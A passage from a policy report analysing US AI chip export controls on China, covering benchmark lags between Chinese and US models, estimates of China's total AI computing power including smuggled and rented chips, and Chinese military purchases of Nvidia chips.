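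The US government has its own estimate. CAISI (2026), the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and concluded that it was about eight months behind. CAISI used nine benchmarks in five fields. Two of the benchmarks were private, which makes it harder for a developer to train a model on the questions. These are some of the results, as percentages of tasks solved:

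| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | 96 | 95 | 96 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 96 | 91 | 90 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | 81 | 79 | 74 |
| PortBench (software, private) | 78 | 60 | 44 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles, private) | 79 | 63 | 46 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | 71 | 46 | 32 |

DeepSeek's model was level or nearly level in mathematics and science and far behind in the last three rows. On CAISI's combined scale, it scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. Each 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten, so the 460-point gap multiplies them by about 14. On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 per cent of the time.

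On the tests DeepSeek chose, the same model matched US models only about two months old. yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* found a similar lag of 2.2 months on the Artificial Analysis index. There are other reasons to be cautious about CAISI's figure. Its parent department also runs the export controls, and a long lag makes them look more effective. Outsiders cannot check the private tests. CAISI gave each field equal weight, so a single hacking benchmark accounts for a fifth of the result. CAISI estimated DeepSeek's score on that benchmark from a sample of the tasks.

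CAISI committed to its set of benchmarks before seeing the results, and it reproduced DeepSeek's published GPQA score to rule out a faulty setup. Private tests also produce longer lags in *How far behind are open models?*, which compares 17 benchmarks and finds open-weight models eight to ten months behind on private ones and four to six months behind on public ones. Eight months is probably a fair estimate for work that DeepSeek had not specifically trained its model to do, but too long for the kinds of task in public benchmarks.

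### Open-weight models against closed ones

Many of the figures quoted about China compare open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed ones, which only their developers can run. This gap is often similar to the gap between China and the US, because nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight and the leading US models are closed. But the two can differ. When Meta, an American company, released the open-weight Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, it was 71 days behind the closed frontier by Raschka's method, a lag that had nothing to do with China. If a Chinese company kept its best model closed, the open-weight gap would make China look further behind than it was.

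Between January and May 2026, the best open-weight models were on average four months behind the best closed models, according to Epoch AI. Epoch counts an open-weight model as having caught up unless the older closed model is better by a statistically significant margin. If the open-weight model's estimated score has to be higher than the closed model's, the average gap rises to six months. Epoch warns that it may be understating the gap, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests and US companies do not release everything they have.

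Raschka's December figure of about three months for the US lead comes from the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, on which K3.1 Pro scored 337 and Fable 5.2, the leading closed model, scored 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind Fable 5.2. By this measure, US companies lead overall, but Chinese companies lead them by about three months in open-weight models.

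In cybersecurity, the lags in 2026 have mostly been longer. In October, Epoch found that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was six to seven months behind, as Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had estimated four to seven months in July, down from six to ten through most of 2025, according to Clark (2026) in *Import AI 465*. Later in July, AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, jointly tested Kimi K3, which had just beaten every American model at designing web pages. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that in 41 attempts to exploit flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, K3 never managed to run code of its choice on the target. The best US models managed it in 20 of 41 on average.

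K3.1 Pro did better. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that K3.1 Pro matched Anthropic's June model in three simulated attacks on computer networks, and that the gap had "broadly held".

| Source | What it compares | Period | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese and US models | 2023–2025 | 7 months on average, range 4–14 |
| CAISI | Chinese and US models | April 2026 | About 8 months |
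| Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models | January–May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 under the stricter rule |
| Barry | Open-weight and closed models, cybersecurity only | October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| Raschka | Open-weight and closed models | 3 December 2026 | 93 days |

### What else sets the lag

None of these figures measures the effect of the controls, because nobody knows what the lag would have been without them. Several things besides chips affect the lag.

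One is distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that Anthropic has accused Moonshot and other Chinese companies of doing this with millions of exchanges with US models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* adds that Michael Kratsios, the US science adviser, made a similar accusation about K3, and argues that K3's weak cybersecurity results support it. Distillation might lead to weak results there because US companies block many requests for help with hacking, which leaves less to copy. But a developer that put less effort into training its model to hack would get the same results.

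According to the Chinese commentary *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, 2026), Moonshot attributes K3's improvement to its own changes in model design. After K3, US companies strengthened their defences against distillation, and Chinese companies released little of note for more than two months. Some observers took the lull as proof that Chinese companies had depended on copying. Moonshot then released K3.1 Pro, which was closer to the frontier than K3 had been. 佘 considers this the clearest counterexample to the idea that Chinese progress is all distillation. It counts against the strongest version of that idea, but Moonshot could have collected US models' outputs before the defences were strengthened, or got round them.

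If distillation helps Chinese developers a great deal, the measured lag understates how far the chip shortage has set back their ability to advance on their own. In that case, the lag could also grow with no change in China's chip supply, simply because Anthropic and OpenAI got better at blocking suspicious accounts.

Published research helps followers too. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using the public methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data cut the computing power needed for a given result by a factor of 12, and better model designs and training methods cut it by a factor of 3.7. Chinese developers can download these methods and datasets as easily as American ones can. The experiments were tiny by industry standards and covered only the first stage of training, so they leave out any unpublished knowledge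 the leading companies have about the later stages.

The United States probably has an advantage in talent and money. According to scaling01, US companies have more data and talent as well as more computing power, so some of the US lead would presumably exist without export controls. If DeepSeek's founder is right, a lack of money may not have held the company back, but it may be more of a problem for smaller Chinese companies.

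US companies have also built models that they have not released. Anthropic's staff had access to a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, and the public got a model of about the same ability, Fable 5, on 9 June. The US therefore reached that level about 15 weeks before a comparable model was public. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 (2026) reports in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* that Anthropic has since disclosed three more internal models, from August, September and November, and that the November model is well ahead of Fable 5.2. Chinese companies presumably have unreleased models as well, but they have disclosed less about them.

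US companies can shorten the measured lead simply by holding models back. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that companies adopt common limits on capability and stay below each one until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. If US companies did this and Chinese companies did not, the lead would shrink even if the chip controls worked perfectly.

### How much of the lead comes from chips

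Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that better algorithms have been the main source of growth in capabilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and outsiders have typically overestimated the number. According to 机器之心, Kaplan's colleague Sam McCandlish added that many of the models took far fewer.

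This weakens one argument for the controls, that China won't be able to train frontier models because it can't assemble enough chips for a single very large run. At the rate given earlier for H100s, 30,000 of them could perform 10²⁶ operations in a little over three months. That is a lot of hardware, but far fewer chips than the millions in Harithas's long-term scenario.

Kaplan also calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The two statements are compatible because researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, most of which fail, and a company with ten times the chips can try many more ideas. Some of what looks like algorithmic progress may therefore be an effect of having more chips. An analyst who compares only final training runs will miss this effect, because those runs don't include the experiments.

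A rough calculation gives an idea of how a shortage of chips turns into a lag. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that each year developers need about six times less training compute to reach the same capability. Suppose a Chinese developer has a tenth of its American rival's computing power and learns of every new method at once. It can match the rival's model when efficiency has improved tenfold:

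lag in years = ln(10) / ln(6) ≈ 1.3

The lag is then about 15 months, or less if the developer's own supply of chips grows in the meantime. If the shortfall without the controls would have been only twofold, the lag would have been under five months, and the controls would account for the other ten or eleven months. Both shortfalls are hypothetical, and nobody knows how large the shortfall would actually have been without the controls.

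The measured lags are shorter than the 15 months that a tenfold compute shortage would cause at Epoch's rate of efficiency gains. Either the best Chinese developers face a smaller shortage, or followers gain efficiency faster than that rate. *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* argues for the second explanation, estimating that efficiency improves 16 to 60 times a year for developers matching a level that someone else has already reached. At 60 times a year, a tenfold shortage would put a developer about seven months behind.

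A commenter on that post objected that the result depends on a few models, such as xAI's Grok 3, whose developers used huge amounts of computing power to make up for inefficient methods. In a similar case in Epoch's data, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released six months after xAI's Grok 4, scored slightly higher with about one eighty-sixth of the estimated training compute, though Epoch labels the Grok figure speculative. The comparison probably reflects Grok 4's inefficiency as much as Moonshot's skill. The commenter accepts that followers can match such models with much less compute, which is what matters for the length of a lead.

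Chips therefore probably explain a substantial part of the US lead, mainly because more chips let researchers run more experiments. The available evidence is not enough to estimate how much of the lead comes from the controls.

### How people read a lag of several months

Axios reports that until July 2026, US policymakers and AI executives took comfort in estimates that China was six to twelve months behind. When Kimi K3 appeared, Axios reported that America's commanding lead was gone. K3 was still one to six months behind, according to scaling01's figures.

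The United States has stayed ahead in frontier AI for all four years of the controls, and each month of lead now covers more progress than it used to. Nathan Lambert's newsletter Interconnects describes open-weight models as in "perpetual catch-up" because closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible. For people who share Sullivan's aim, this roughly counts as success, provided the lead would have been shorter without the controls.

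Others expected the controls to have a larger effect each year, as training runs outgrew the chips China could get, until the US led by years. To them the same record looks like failure, because the lag reached 14 months in 2024 and was eight months or less in the 2026 comparisons of the two countries' released models. But at Epoch's sixfold annual rate, a three-year lead over a rival that learns every new method immediately would require 6³, or 216, times as much computing power. Such a lead would probably also require US companies to keep their methods secret and stop others from copying their models' outputs, and chip controls do neither.

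## China's total computing power

At the end of 2025, Chinese organisations probably owned or rented AI chips equivalent to between two and four million H100s. The range is wide because Chinese companies get computing power from legal imports, domestic factories, smugglers and data centres abroad, and the last two leave few public records. A much narrower range would make it easier to judge whether the controls are limiting China's computing power.

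### Converting chips to a common unit

To add up different chips, analysts use this formula:

H100-equivalents = number of chips × (chip's peak speed ÷ H100's peak speed)

Epoch AI takes each chip's highest speed with 8-bit numbers. The H100 manages about 2 × 10¹⁵ such operations a second, twice its speed with the 16-bit numbers assumed in the earlier training examples. Aqib Zakaria used the same method in ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an attempt by a newsletter on Chinese technology to count every AI chip available to China. These are the main chips that Chinese customers bought legally up to the end of 2025:

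| Chip | Number | H100-equivalents each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 198,000 | 0.32 | 62,000 |
| Nvidia A800 | 121,000 | 0.32 | 38,000 |
| Nvidia H800 | 116,000 | 1.00 | 116,000 |
| Nvidia H20 | 1,495,000 | 0.15 | 224,000 |
| Huawei Ascend 910B | 600,000 | 0.34 | 202,000 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 650,000 | 0.77 | 499,000 |

The H800 technically complied with the 2022 rule, and Nvidia sold it to China for about a year before BIS restricted it. The 116,000 H800s it sold there added more than half as much computing power as 1.5 million H20s would.

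Peak speed is a poor measure of how well chips do some kinds of work. The H20 has high memory bandwidth, and Zakaria considers it arguably better than the H100 at running finished models, so the formula undervalues H20s, China's largest group of imported chips, for that purpose. The error may be growing, since the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year while its 8-bit computing power grew 2.6 times, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. Epoch's newer index accounts for memory and the links between chips, which the formula ignores. The formula counts an H800 as a full H100, for example, even though Nvidia slowed the H800's connections to other chips to satisfy BIS.

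Other omissions make China's stock look larger than it is. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as bug-prone and poorly documented, so developers get less out of a Huawei chip than its rated speed suggests. Zakaria did not subtract chips that have burnt out. The total also includes new chips that have not been switched on, and Epoch AI's *AI chip sales* notes that installation can take some time after delivery.

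### The count from supply

Zakaria reached a total of 2.8 million H100-equivalents:

| Source | Central estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Capacity rented abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000–1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

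The figure for legal imports is the most reliable, because the sellers are listed companies whose accounts show their sales in China fairly accurately. Huawei, whose output depends on how much high-bandwidth memory it can get, made more than three-quarters of the domestic total. Nine other companies, led by Alibaba, made nearly all the rest.

The four low ends add up to about 1.75 million and the four high ends to about 4.8 million, close to the ends of Zakaria's range for the total. The true total would be near either end only if all four estimates were badly wrong in the same direction. If the errors are independent, a 90 per cent range is more like 2.2 to 4 million, although the ranges for smuggling and rental are partly guesswork.

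A reader of ChinaTalk's article pointed out that a Chinese government speech put the country's AI computing power at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. A petaflop is 10¹⁵ operations a second, so that equals about 1.6 million H100s if officials counted 16-bit operations, or 0.8 million if they counted 8-bit ones. The higher number is close to the 1.8 million that Zakaria estimates are inside China.

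### Smuggled chips

The most detailed estimate of chip smuggling is in Isabel Juniewicz's *Diversion and resale* (Epoch AI, 2026). She first counted chips that left legitimate supply chains, then chips on sale in China.

Public allegations of diverted or missing chips added up to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Two cases make up about nine-tenths of this total. In one, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of sending $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips to a front company that passed servers on to China. In the other, Megaspeed, a cloud provider in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia found equipment equal to only about 86,000 of them at Megaspeed's sites. Courts have not yet ruled on most of the allegations, and some of the chips may never have reached China.

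Juniewicz then had to guess how much smuggling had gone undetected. She assumed that journalists and investigators find between 10 and 80 per cent of all smuggling, with a median of 25 per cent, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. This guess affects the estimate more than any of the evidence does. If 300,000 detected H100-equivalents really had reached China, the true total would be 375,000 at a detection rate of 80 per cent and 3 million at a rate of 10 per cent. After discounting the weaker allegations, she got a median of 530,000 from this side.

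For the Chinese side, she multiplied the number of dealers by the number of chips each one sells, which gave a median of 700,000 chips. Reporters had found dozens of dealers in 2024, some selling a few chips at a time and others thousands. Her combined estimate is 660,000 chips, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

Zakaria's lower figure of 452,000 builds on an estimate by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, that smugglers moved about 140,000 chips in 2024. For 2025, he ran a simulation 200,000 times, each time choosing random values for the uncertain quantities. The Supermicro indictment raised his median estimate by 30 per cent, from 240,000 H100-equivalents to 312,000. Juniewicz's total is higher partly because she assumed that about half the chips smuggled in 2025 belonged to Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation. One Blackwell model, the B200,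 counts as about 2.5 H100s.

In September 2026, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* used trade records to check the scale of smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Selling restricted chips is legal inside China, so a Chinese importer has less reason to hide them than a Malaysian exporter does. At the prices in the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents. Some of the servers may have held no AI chips, and customs agencies often classify the same goods differently. But this is only one route, and the gap makes the lowest estimates of smuggling hard to believe. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit networks, also found restricted chips in Chinese records. The group thinks its count is almost certainly too low, because the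 count covers only six months and only chips that the documents name.

Epoch describes 660,000 as roughly a third of China's total, but that total excludes rented capacity. If Juniewicz's figure replaces the one in Zakaria's count, smuggled chips make up about 22 per cent of that count.

### Rented capacity

Zakaria calls his figure for remote access "the mother of all uncertainties". He listed the clusters that Chinese companies are known or thought to use abroad, estimated a range of sizes for each, and applied a multiplier to account for undiscovered clusters. His largest unknown is a site in Johor, Malaysia, that the US cloud company Oracle built for ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. All four large American cloud companies declined to tell him how much of their capacity serves Chinese customers.

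Some contracts are public. Tencent, for example, agreed to pay a Japanese provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s, or about 37,500 H100-equivalents, according to Carnegie Endowment (2026). Zakaria's estimate of a million H100-equivalents equals about 27 deals of that size.

In *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (May 2026), Cassia King estimates that Chinese companies rent between 670,000 and about 9 million H100-equivalents. For the upper limit, King started from the 20 million H100-equivalents that the leading chip designers had sold worldwide since 2022. She subtracted sales to China and to companies that don't rent out chips, which left 16 million, and then the capacity that US frontier developers use, which left 11 million. Accounting for smaller buyers reduced this to about 9 million. The lower limit is the sum of the rentals that journalists and companies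 have reported. King thinks the true figure is probably near the lower limit if those reports are accurate.

Chinese developers seem able to use rented chips abroad for large training runs. Zakaria doubted this because of the delay in sending data over long distances, but a training run exchanges most of its data between chips inside the data centre, so the distance to Beijing matters little. People in the industry told the Chinese magazine Caijing (财经) that many companies now train abroad and run their finished models at home (*中国公司使用东南亚算力风险正在抬升*). Kratsios, the US science adviser, has alleged that Moonshot trained its models on a cluster of Nvidia's advanced GB300 chips in Thailand. If this pattern is common, rented chips matter more to frontier training than their share of China's total computing power suggests.

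### The count from demand

Nick Corvino worked in the opposite direction, from what Chinese companies do with AI to the number of chips they would need, in the second part of ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*. He and Zakaria did not compare numbers until both had finished. His calculation has four steps:

1. Running models for chatbots, businesses, video generation, surveillance and other uses keeps the equivalent of 237,000 H100s busy around the clock.
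2. Chips that serve users are busy about 55 per cent of the time, so this work needs 237,000 ÷ 0.55, or about 431,000.
3. Training and research use 298 million H100-hours a year. A training chip works for about 2,336 hours a year, so this takes another 128,000.
4. The total so far is about 558,000. Only about 20 per cent of all the chips China has acquired are in operation at any moment, so the full stock is 558,000 ÷ 0.20, or 2.8 million.

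The result matches Zakaria's, but the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because Corvino based the 20 per cent on conversations and on the range others propose. He thinks anything from 10 to 30 per cent is plausible, which would put the stock between 1.9 and 5.6 million.

Corvino also seems to allow for some idle time twice. Step 3 already assumes that training chips stand idle for eight months of the year, and he then cites idle training hardware to help explain the low figure in step 4. If 20 per cent is instead the average share of the whole stock's capacity in use, the calculation should start from the average capacity in use, which is 237,000 for running models and about 34,000 for training. Dividing the sum by 0.20 gives only 1.4 million. Corvino's count makes a total of 10 million look unlikely, but it is too imprecise to distinguish 1.5 million from 3 million.

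### Forecasts for 2026 and the November rule

Erich Grunewald, who helped produce the Center for a New American Security's smuggling estimate, forecast that China would acquire the equivalent of about 320,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips in 2026, with a range of 150,000 to 600,000. If a B300 counts the same as a B200, that is about 800,000 H100-equivalents (roughly 375,000 to 1.5 million). He expected legally imported H200s to make up about 60 per cent of this total and Huawei chips made in China to make up a quarter. He did not count rented chips.

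Later estimates are higher. In October 2026 the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, expected China to have 4.6 million H100-equivalents by the end of the year, according to 정 (2026), *中 AI 연산력 46% 엔비디아 칩 의존"...통제 시 큰 타격 예상*. IFP estimated that 24 per cent of this would be rented capacity and 22 per cent smuggled chips. Without the rented capacity, China would have about 3.5 million, compared with the 1.8 million that Zakaria found inside the country a year earlier. The difference of 1.7 million is twice Grunewald's central forecast and slightly above the top of his range. Some of the difference may come from method, since IFP and ChinaTalk counted separately. Still, China probably acquired more chips in 2026 than Grunewald expected, and smugglers probably supplied more of them.

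IFP also projected 8.8 million for the end of 2027, with rented capacity growing from 1 million to 2.8 million. It based this on trends from before BIS extended the controls to remote access. Under the new rule, cloud providers have until February 2027 to get a licence for their larger Chinese customers or stop serving them. 정 reports that Nvidia has told its partners to halt server shipments to four South-East Asian countries. The day after the rule took effect, a company that had supplied Nvidia computing power to Alibaba cancelled a land purchase in Malaysia. If the rule holds, the projection for rented capacity is far too high.

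### Growth, share and ratio

Epoch AI puts the world total at 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) finds that Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of that total, excluding smuggled and rented chips, while Google alone owned about a quarter. Zakaria's figure of 2.8 million for China, which includes smuggled and rented chips, would be 14 per cent.

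Epoch later counted computing power by location. Companies package nearly all advanced AI chips in Taiwan, so Epoch used customs records to follow the chips from there. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026) reports that Epoch found 72 per cent of the computing power acquired since 2022 had gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, a share that includes chips made in China.

Those shares imply that the United States has about seven times as much computing power as China, which matches Dan Wang's figure in the Hoover Institution's *America and China*. Other published ratios are higher. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026) reports IFP's estimate of about 16 to 1 for training alone. King expects the chips that China owns in 2026 to amount to less than 5 per cent of the US total, a ratio of more than 20 to 1. The ratio depends on whether analysts include rented,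 smuggled and domestic chips, and whether they count all computing power or only what developers use for training.

China's own growth gives a different impression from any of these ratios. The table below starts with Zakaria's count and ends with IFP's. It assumes that the world total grew 2.6-fold in 2026, as 8-bit computing power recently did. According to 何, the United States had about 75 per cent of the total at the end of 2025 and got 78 per cent of new capacity in the first half of 2026. The table applies that 78 per cent to the whole year.

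| | End of 2025 | End of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| China's stock | 2.8 million | 4.6 million |
| World total | 20 million | 52 million |
| US stock | 15 million | 40 million |
| China's share of the world total | 14% | 9% |
| US stock as a multiple of China's | 5.4 | 8.7 |

China's stock grew by 64 per cent, which suggests the controls failed. But its share of the world total fell by more than a third and the US advantage over it grew, which suggests they succeeded. China's share and the ratio of US to Chinese stock can also support opposite conclusions. Suppose the world total still reached 52 million, but Europe and the Gulf states took most of the new chips and the US stock rose only to 24 million. China's share would still have dropped to 9 per cent, but the ratio would have fallen from 5.4 to 5.2.

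The most useful measure of China's computing power depends on what officials are worried about. If they want to keep China from reaching a specific capability, the most useful measure is its total stock of computing power. Even if that stock stayed constant, China could train a far better model each year if efficiency improves sixfold annually, as Epoch estimates. If officials care about a race between the two countries, the ratio of US to Chinese computing power is more useful. China's share of the world total is the least useful for either purpose, because it also depends on how much other countries buy.

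None of the three figures measures the effect of the controls. US companies have invested heavily in data centres for reasons unrelated to the controls, which would have reduced China's share even if Chinese companies could have bought any chip they wanted. If China had kept its 14 per cent share through 2026, it would have finished the year with 7.3 million H100-equivalents instead of 4.6 million. That difference doesn't measure the effect of the controls either, because the 14 per cent share already reflects three years of restrictions.

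### Counting chips by number

China looks much stronger in a simple count of chips. In CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel*, Harithas projected that the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips at the end of 2025 and China about 4.6 million, a ratio of about 3 to 1. The Chinese total consisted of 790,000 A800s and H800s, 1.9 million H20s and similar chips, and 1.9 million Huawei chips. He left out smuggled and rented chips.

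At the average conversion rates in Zakaria's count, those 4.6 million chips amount to about 1.9 million H100-equivalents. The US stock was about 15 million H100-equivalents, or about 8 times as much. Harithas himself said the gap in computing power was larger than the gap in chip numbers. In Epoch's customs data, China holds 18 per cent of the chips but about 10 per cent of the computing power, so the average AI chip in China is about half as fast as the average chip elsewhere.

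Harithas's projection for China also seems to have been too high. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* puts Huawei's shipments at 507,000 in 2024 and 805,000 in 2025, about 1.3 million in total. Zakaria found fewer than 240,000 A800s and H800s, and BIS restricted the H20 partway through 2025. With these later figures, the categories in Harithas's projection add up to about 3 million chips.

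### Whether one laboratory can gather enough chips

Harithas thought these totals mattered less than whether China could supply one laboratory well enough to match the best American ones. He compared this to nuclear deterrence, in which a country can be secure without matching its rival's arsenal. When he wrote, the largest US cluster had about 100,000 chips. He thought China could already match that and might keep up as clusters grew to 300,000 or 500,000. He expected the government to help by concentrating resources, citing its National Unified Computing Power Network, which is meant to pool computing power across the country like an electricity grid.

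Satellite images now provide some evidence. Huawei's campus in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, is one of the largest AI data centres in China. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that it had 81,000 H100-equivalents in August 2026 and will have 141,000 in early 2028. According to *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026), the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has about 14 times Horinger's current capacity. By Epoch AI's count, the largest AI data centre in the world had 80,000 H100-equivalents in August 2024, and the record has doubled every seven months since, so Horinger is about two years behind.

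But Horinger is big enough for a frontier training run. If its chips worked as efficiently as H100s, the whole site could perform 10²⁶ operations in about five weeks. According to Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, most of the Claude models that the company released in 2026 took fewer operations than that to train. Huawei's chips are probably less efficient, and the site likely serves many customers, so a real run there would take longer. Even so, a lack of chips in one place doesn't prevent a Chinese developer from training a model with that many operations. Harithas has been right about this so far, and the rented clusters in South-East Asia strengthen his case.

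RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) accepts that chip controls have trouble stopping an individual training run but argues that they affect the AI industry as a whole much more. Total computing power limits how many experiments developers can run and how many people can use the finished models.

Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates that a leading US laboratory has about 3.5 times the computing power of its Chinese counterpart, which might make its research about 1.9 times as fast if their models were equally capable. On these numbers, research speed rises roughly with the square root of computing power, because some experiments have to wait for the results of others. Running finished models has no such limit, so the overall US advantage in computing power, which Parrack puts at 9 to 1, would let the United States run about nine times as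 many AI workers.

Corvino assumes that one H100-equivalent produces about 800,000 tokens (words or parts of words) an hour. At that rate, a million more H100-equivalents, busy 55 per cent of the time, would produce over 10 trillion tokens a day. That is enough to give a billion people 10,000 tokens each, or to run a smaller number of agents that work all day.

China could devote all its chips to one laboratory, as Harithas feared, but it would have to give up most of its other uses of AI. By Corvino's count, more than three-quarters of the chips in active service run finished models. According to one estimate cited in Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit*, OpenAI has about as much computing power as the entire Chinese AI industry, so a Chinese laboratory with every chip in the country would only match a single American company.

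Chinese developers don't seem to be making that choice. According to TechNode (2026), DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei chips at a site in Inner Mongolia, which would be one of the largest known clusters of its kind. The company intends to use the chips to respond to users and currently has no plans to train models on them.

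## The Chinese military's use of AI

Keeping useful technology from a rival's armed forces is the oldest of the five aims. It was the purpose of CoCom, and Congress wrote it into the 2018 Act four years before BIS restricted AI chips. It is also the hardest aim to check, because China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), have strong reasons to hide how they use AI and how well it works. Developers, by contrast, announce their models, and chip sales appear in company accounts and customs records.

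Few people in Washington would dispute the aim of keeping American AI from helping China's military. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) records Senator Elizabeth Warren saying that nobody she had met in either party wanted China's armed forces to turn "America's own AI technology against us." This aim could mean that no Chinese unit should ever run a program on an American chip, or only that American chips should not give China an edge in a war.

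### From the chip to the battlefield

Four things have to happen before an American chip makes the PLA more dangerous:

1. Somebody in China gets access to the chip, by buying or renting it.
2. They use it to train a model, or to run one.
3. The military builds the model into a weapon, a command system or an office task such as translation.
4. The result makes a difference in a war.

*The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, by McFaul and Bresnick, distinguishes two ways the Chinese military can benefit from American chips. The direct way is for a military unit to get the chips itself. The indirect way is for a civilian company to train a model on them and for the military to adopt the finished model, without having to obtain the chips. Both researchers work at CSET, which has collected thousands of the PLA's public tenders, the notices in which a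 unit describes what it wants and invites companies to bid. Most of the public evidence on the military's use of AI comes from such tenders.

### Military purchases of chips

*PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026) summarises a study by WireScreen, a company that sells data on Chinese businesses. The study covers more than 3,800 military and government procurement records from 2019 to 2025, of which over 540 name a particular AI chip. Nvidia's A100 appears in 177 records, the A800 in 70, the H100 in 58 and the H800 in 17. The buyers came from every major branch of the PLA.

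All 70 A800 records date from the year or so when Nvidia could legally sell that chip to China. The A100 went on sale in 2020, so its 177 records average a little over 30 a year. Military buyers seem to have found it easier to get chips when a legal version existed, which suggests that the restrictions hindered them. But demand for AI chips rose everywhere in 2023, so the comparison is only suggestive.

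The New York Times' *Chinese Military Sought Nvidia Chips for Years, Report Says* (2026) points out that the records show suppliers' agreements to deliver chips, but not the deliveries themselves. John Costello told the newspaper that his WireScreen study showed "directly and irrefutably" that US technology was equipping the Chinese military. That claim is too strong because the agreements don't prove delivery, though suppliers probably fulfilled at least some of them.

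Several later reports concern chips that buyers apparently did receive. Leong's *NVIDIA H200 AI Chips Slipped Past US Bans Into Chinese Military University* (2026) describes procurement records showing that a university with close ties to military research had acquired H200s. Radio Free Asia's *US-sanctioned Jinan Supercomputing Center still gets Nvidia AI products* (2026) reports the same of a state computing centre. In his Senate testimony, *AI and the American Dream* (2026), David Feith of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, cited a Reuters report that two universities close to the PLA, both already on the Entity List, were among the buyers of Supermicro's servers.

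A chip at a military-linked institution may still be used for civilian work. *Nvidia Chips Used at Chinese Lab Studying Taiwan Invasion, NYT Journalist Says* (The Intellectualist, 2026) reports that a journalist said on CNN that Zhejiang Lab, a research institute, used Nvidia chips and that researchers there had studied a possible invasion of Taiwan. These claims could both be true even if the chips were not used in the invasion study.

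The quantities in the tenders are small. Neowin's *China's military reportedly tried to acquire Nvidia chips for AI servers* lists some, and McFaul and Bresnick and The New York Times give others:

| Date | What the unit asked for | Stated purpose | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | Four servers with A100s | Must support hashcat, a password-cracking tool | The New York Times |
| July 2024 | 10 million core-hours on a supercomputer, with access to V100s or A100s | Not given | McFaul and Bresnick |
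| May 2025 | Sixteen H100s | Modelling electromagnetic and infrared signatures with DeepSeek and Alibaba models | McFaul and Bresnick |
| July 2025 | A server with H20s | Simulating a "demonstration and verification system" | McFaul and Bresnick |
| Undated | At least eight H20s | Running DeepSeek-R1 | Neowin |

One server with eight H20s can hold DeepSeek-R1, which was among China's best models in early 2025. The model has 671 billion parameters, which take up about 671 gigabytes at one byte each, and the eight chips have 768 gigabytes of memory between them.

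In the largest contract in WireScreen's data, the National University of Defense Technology bought a cluster of 474 nodes, or linked computers, for about $55 million. The university has been on the Entity List since 2015. If each node held eight A100s, as is common, the cluster would equal roughly 1,200 H100-equivalents, or 0.04 per cent of the 2.8 million that ChinaTalk estimated for all of China.

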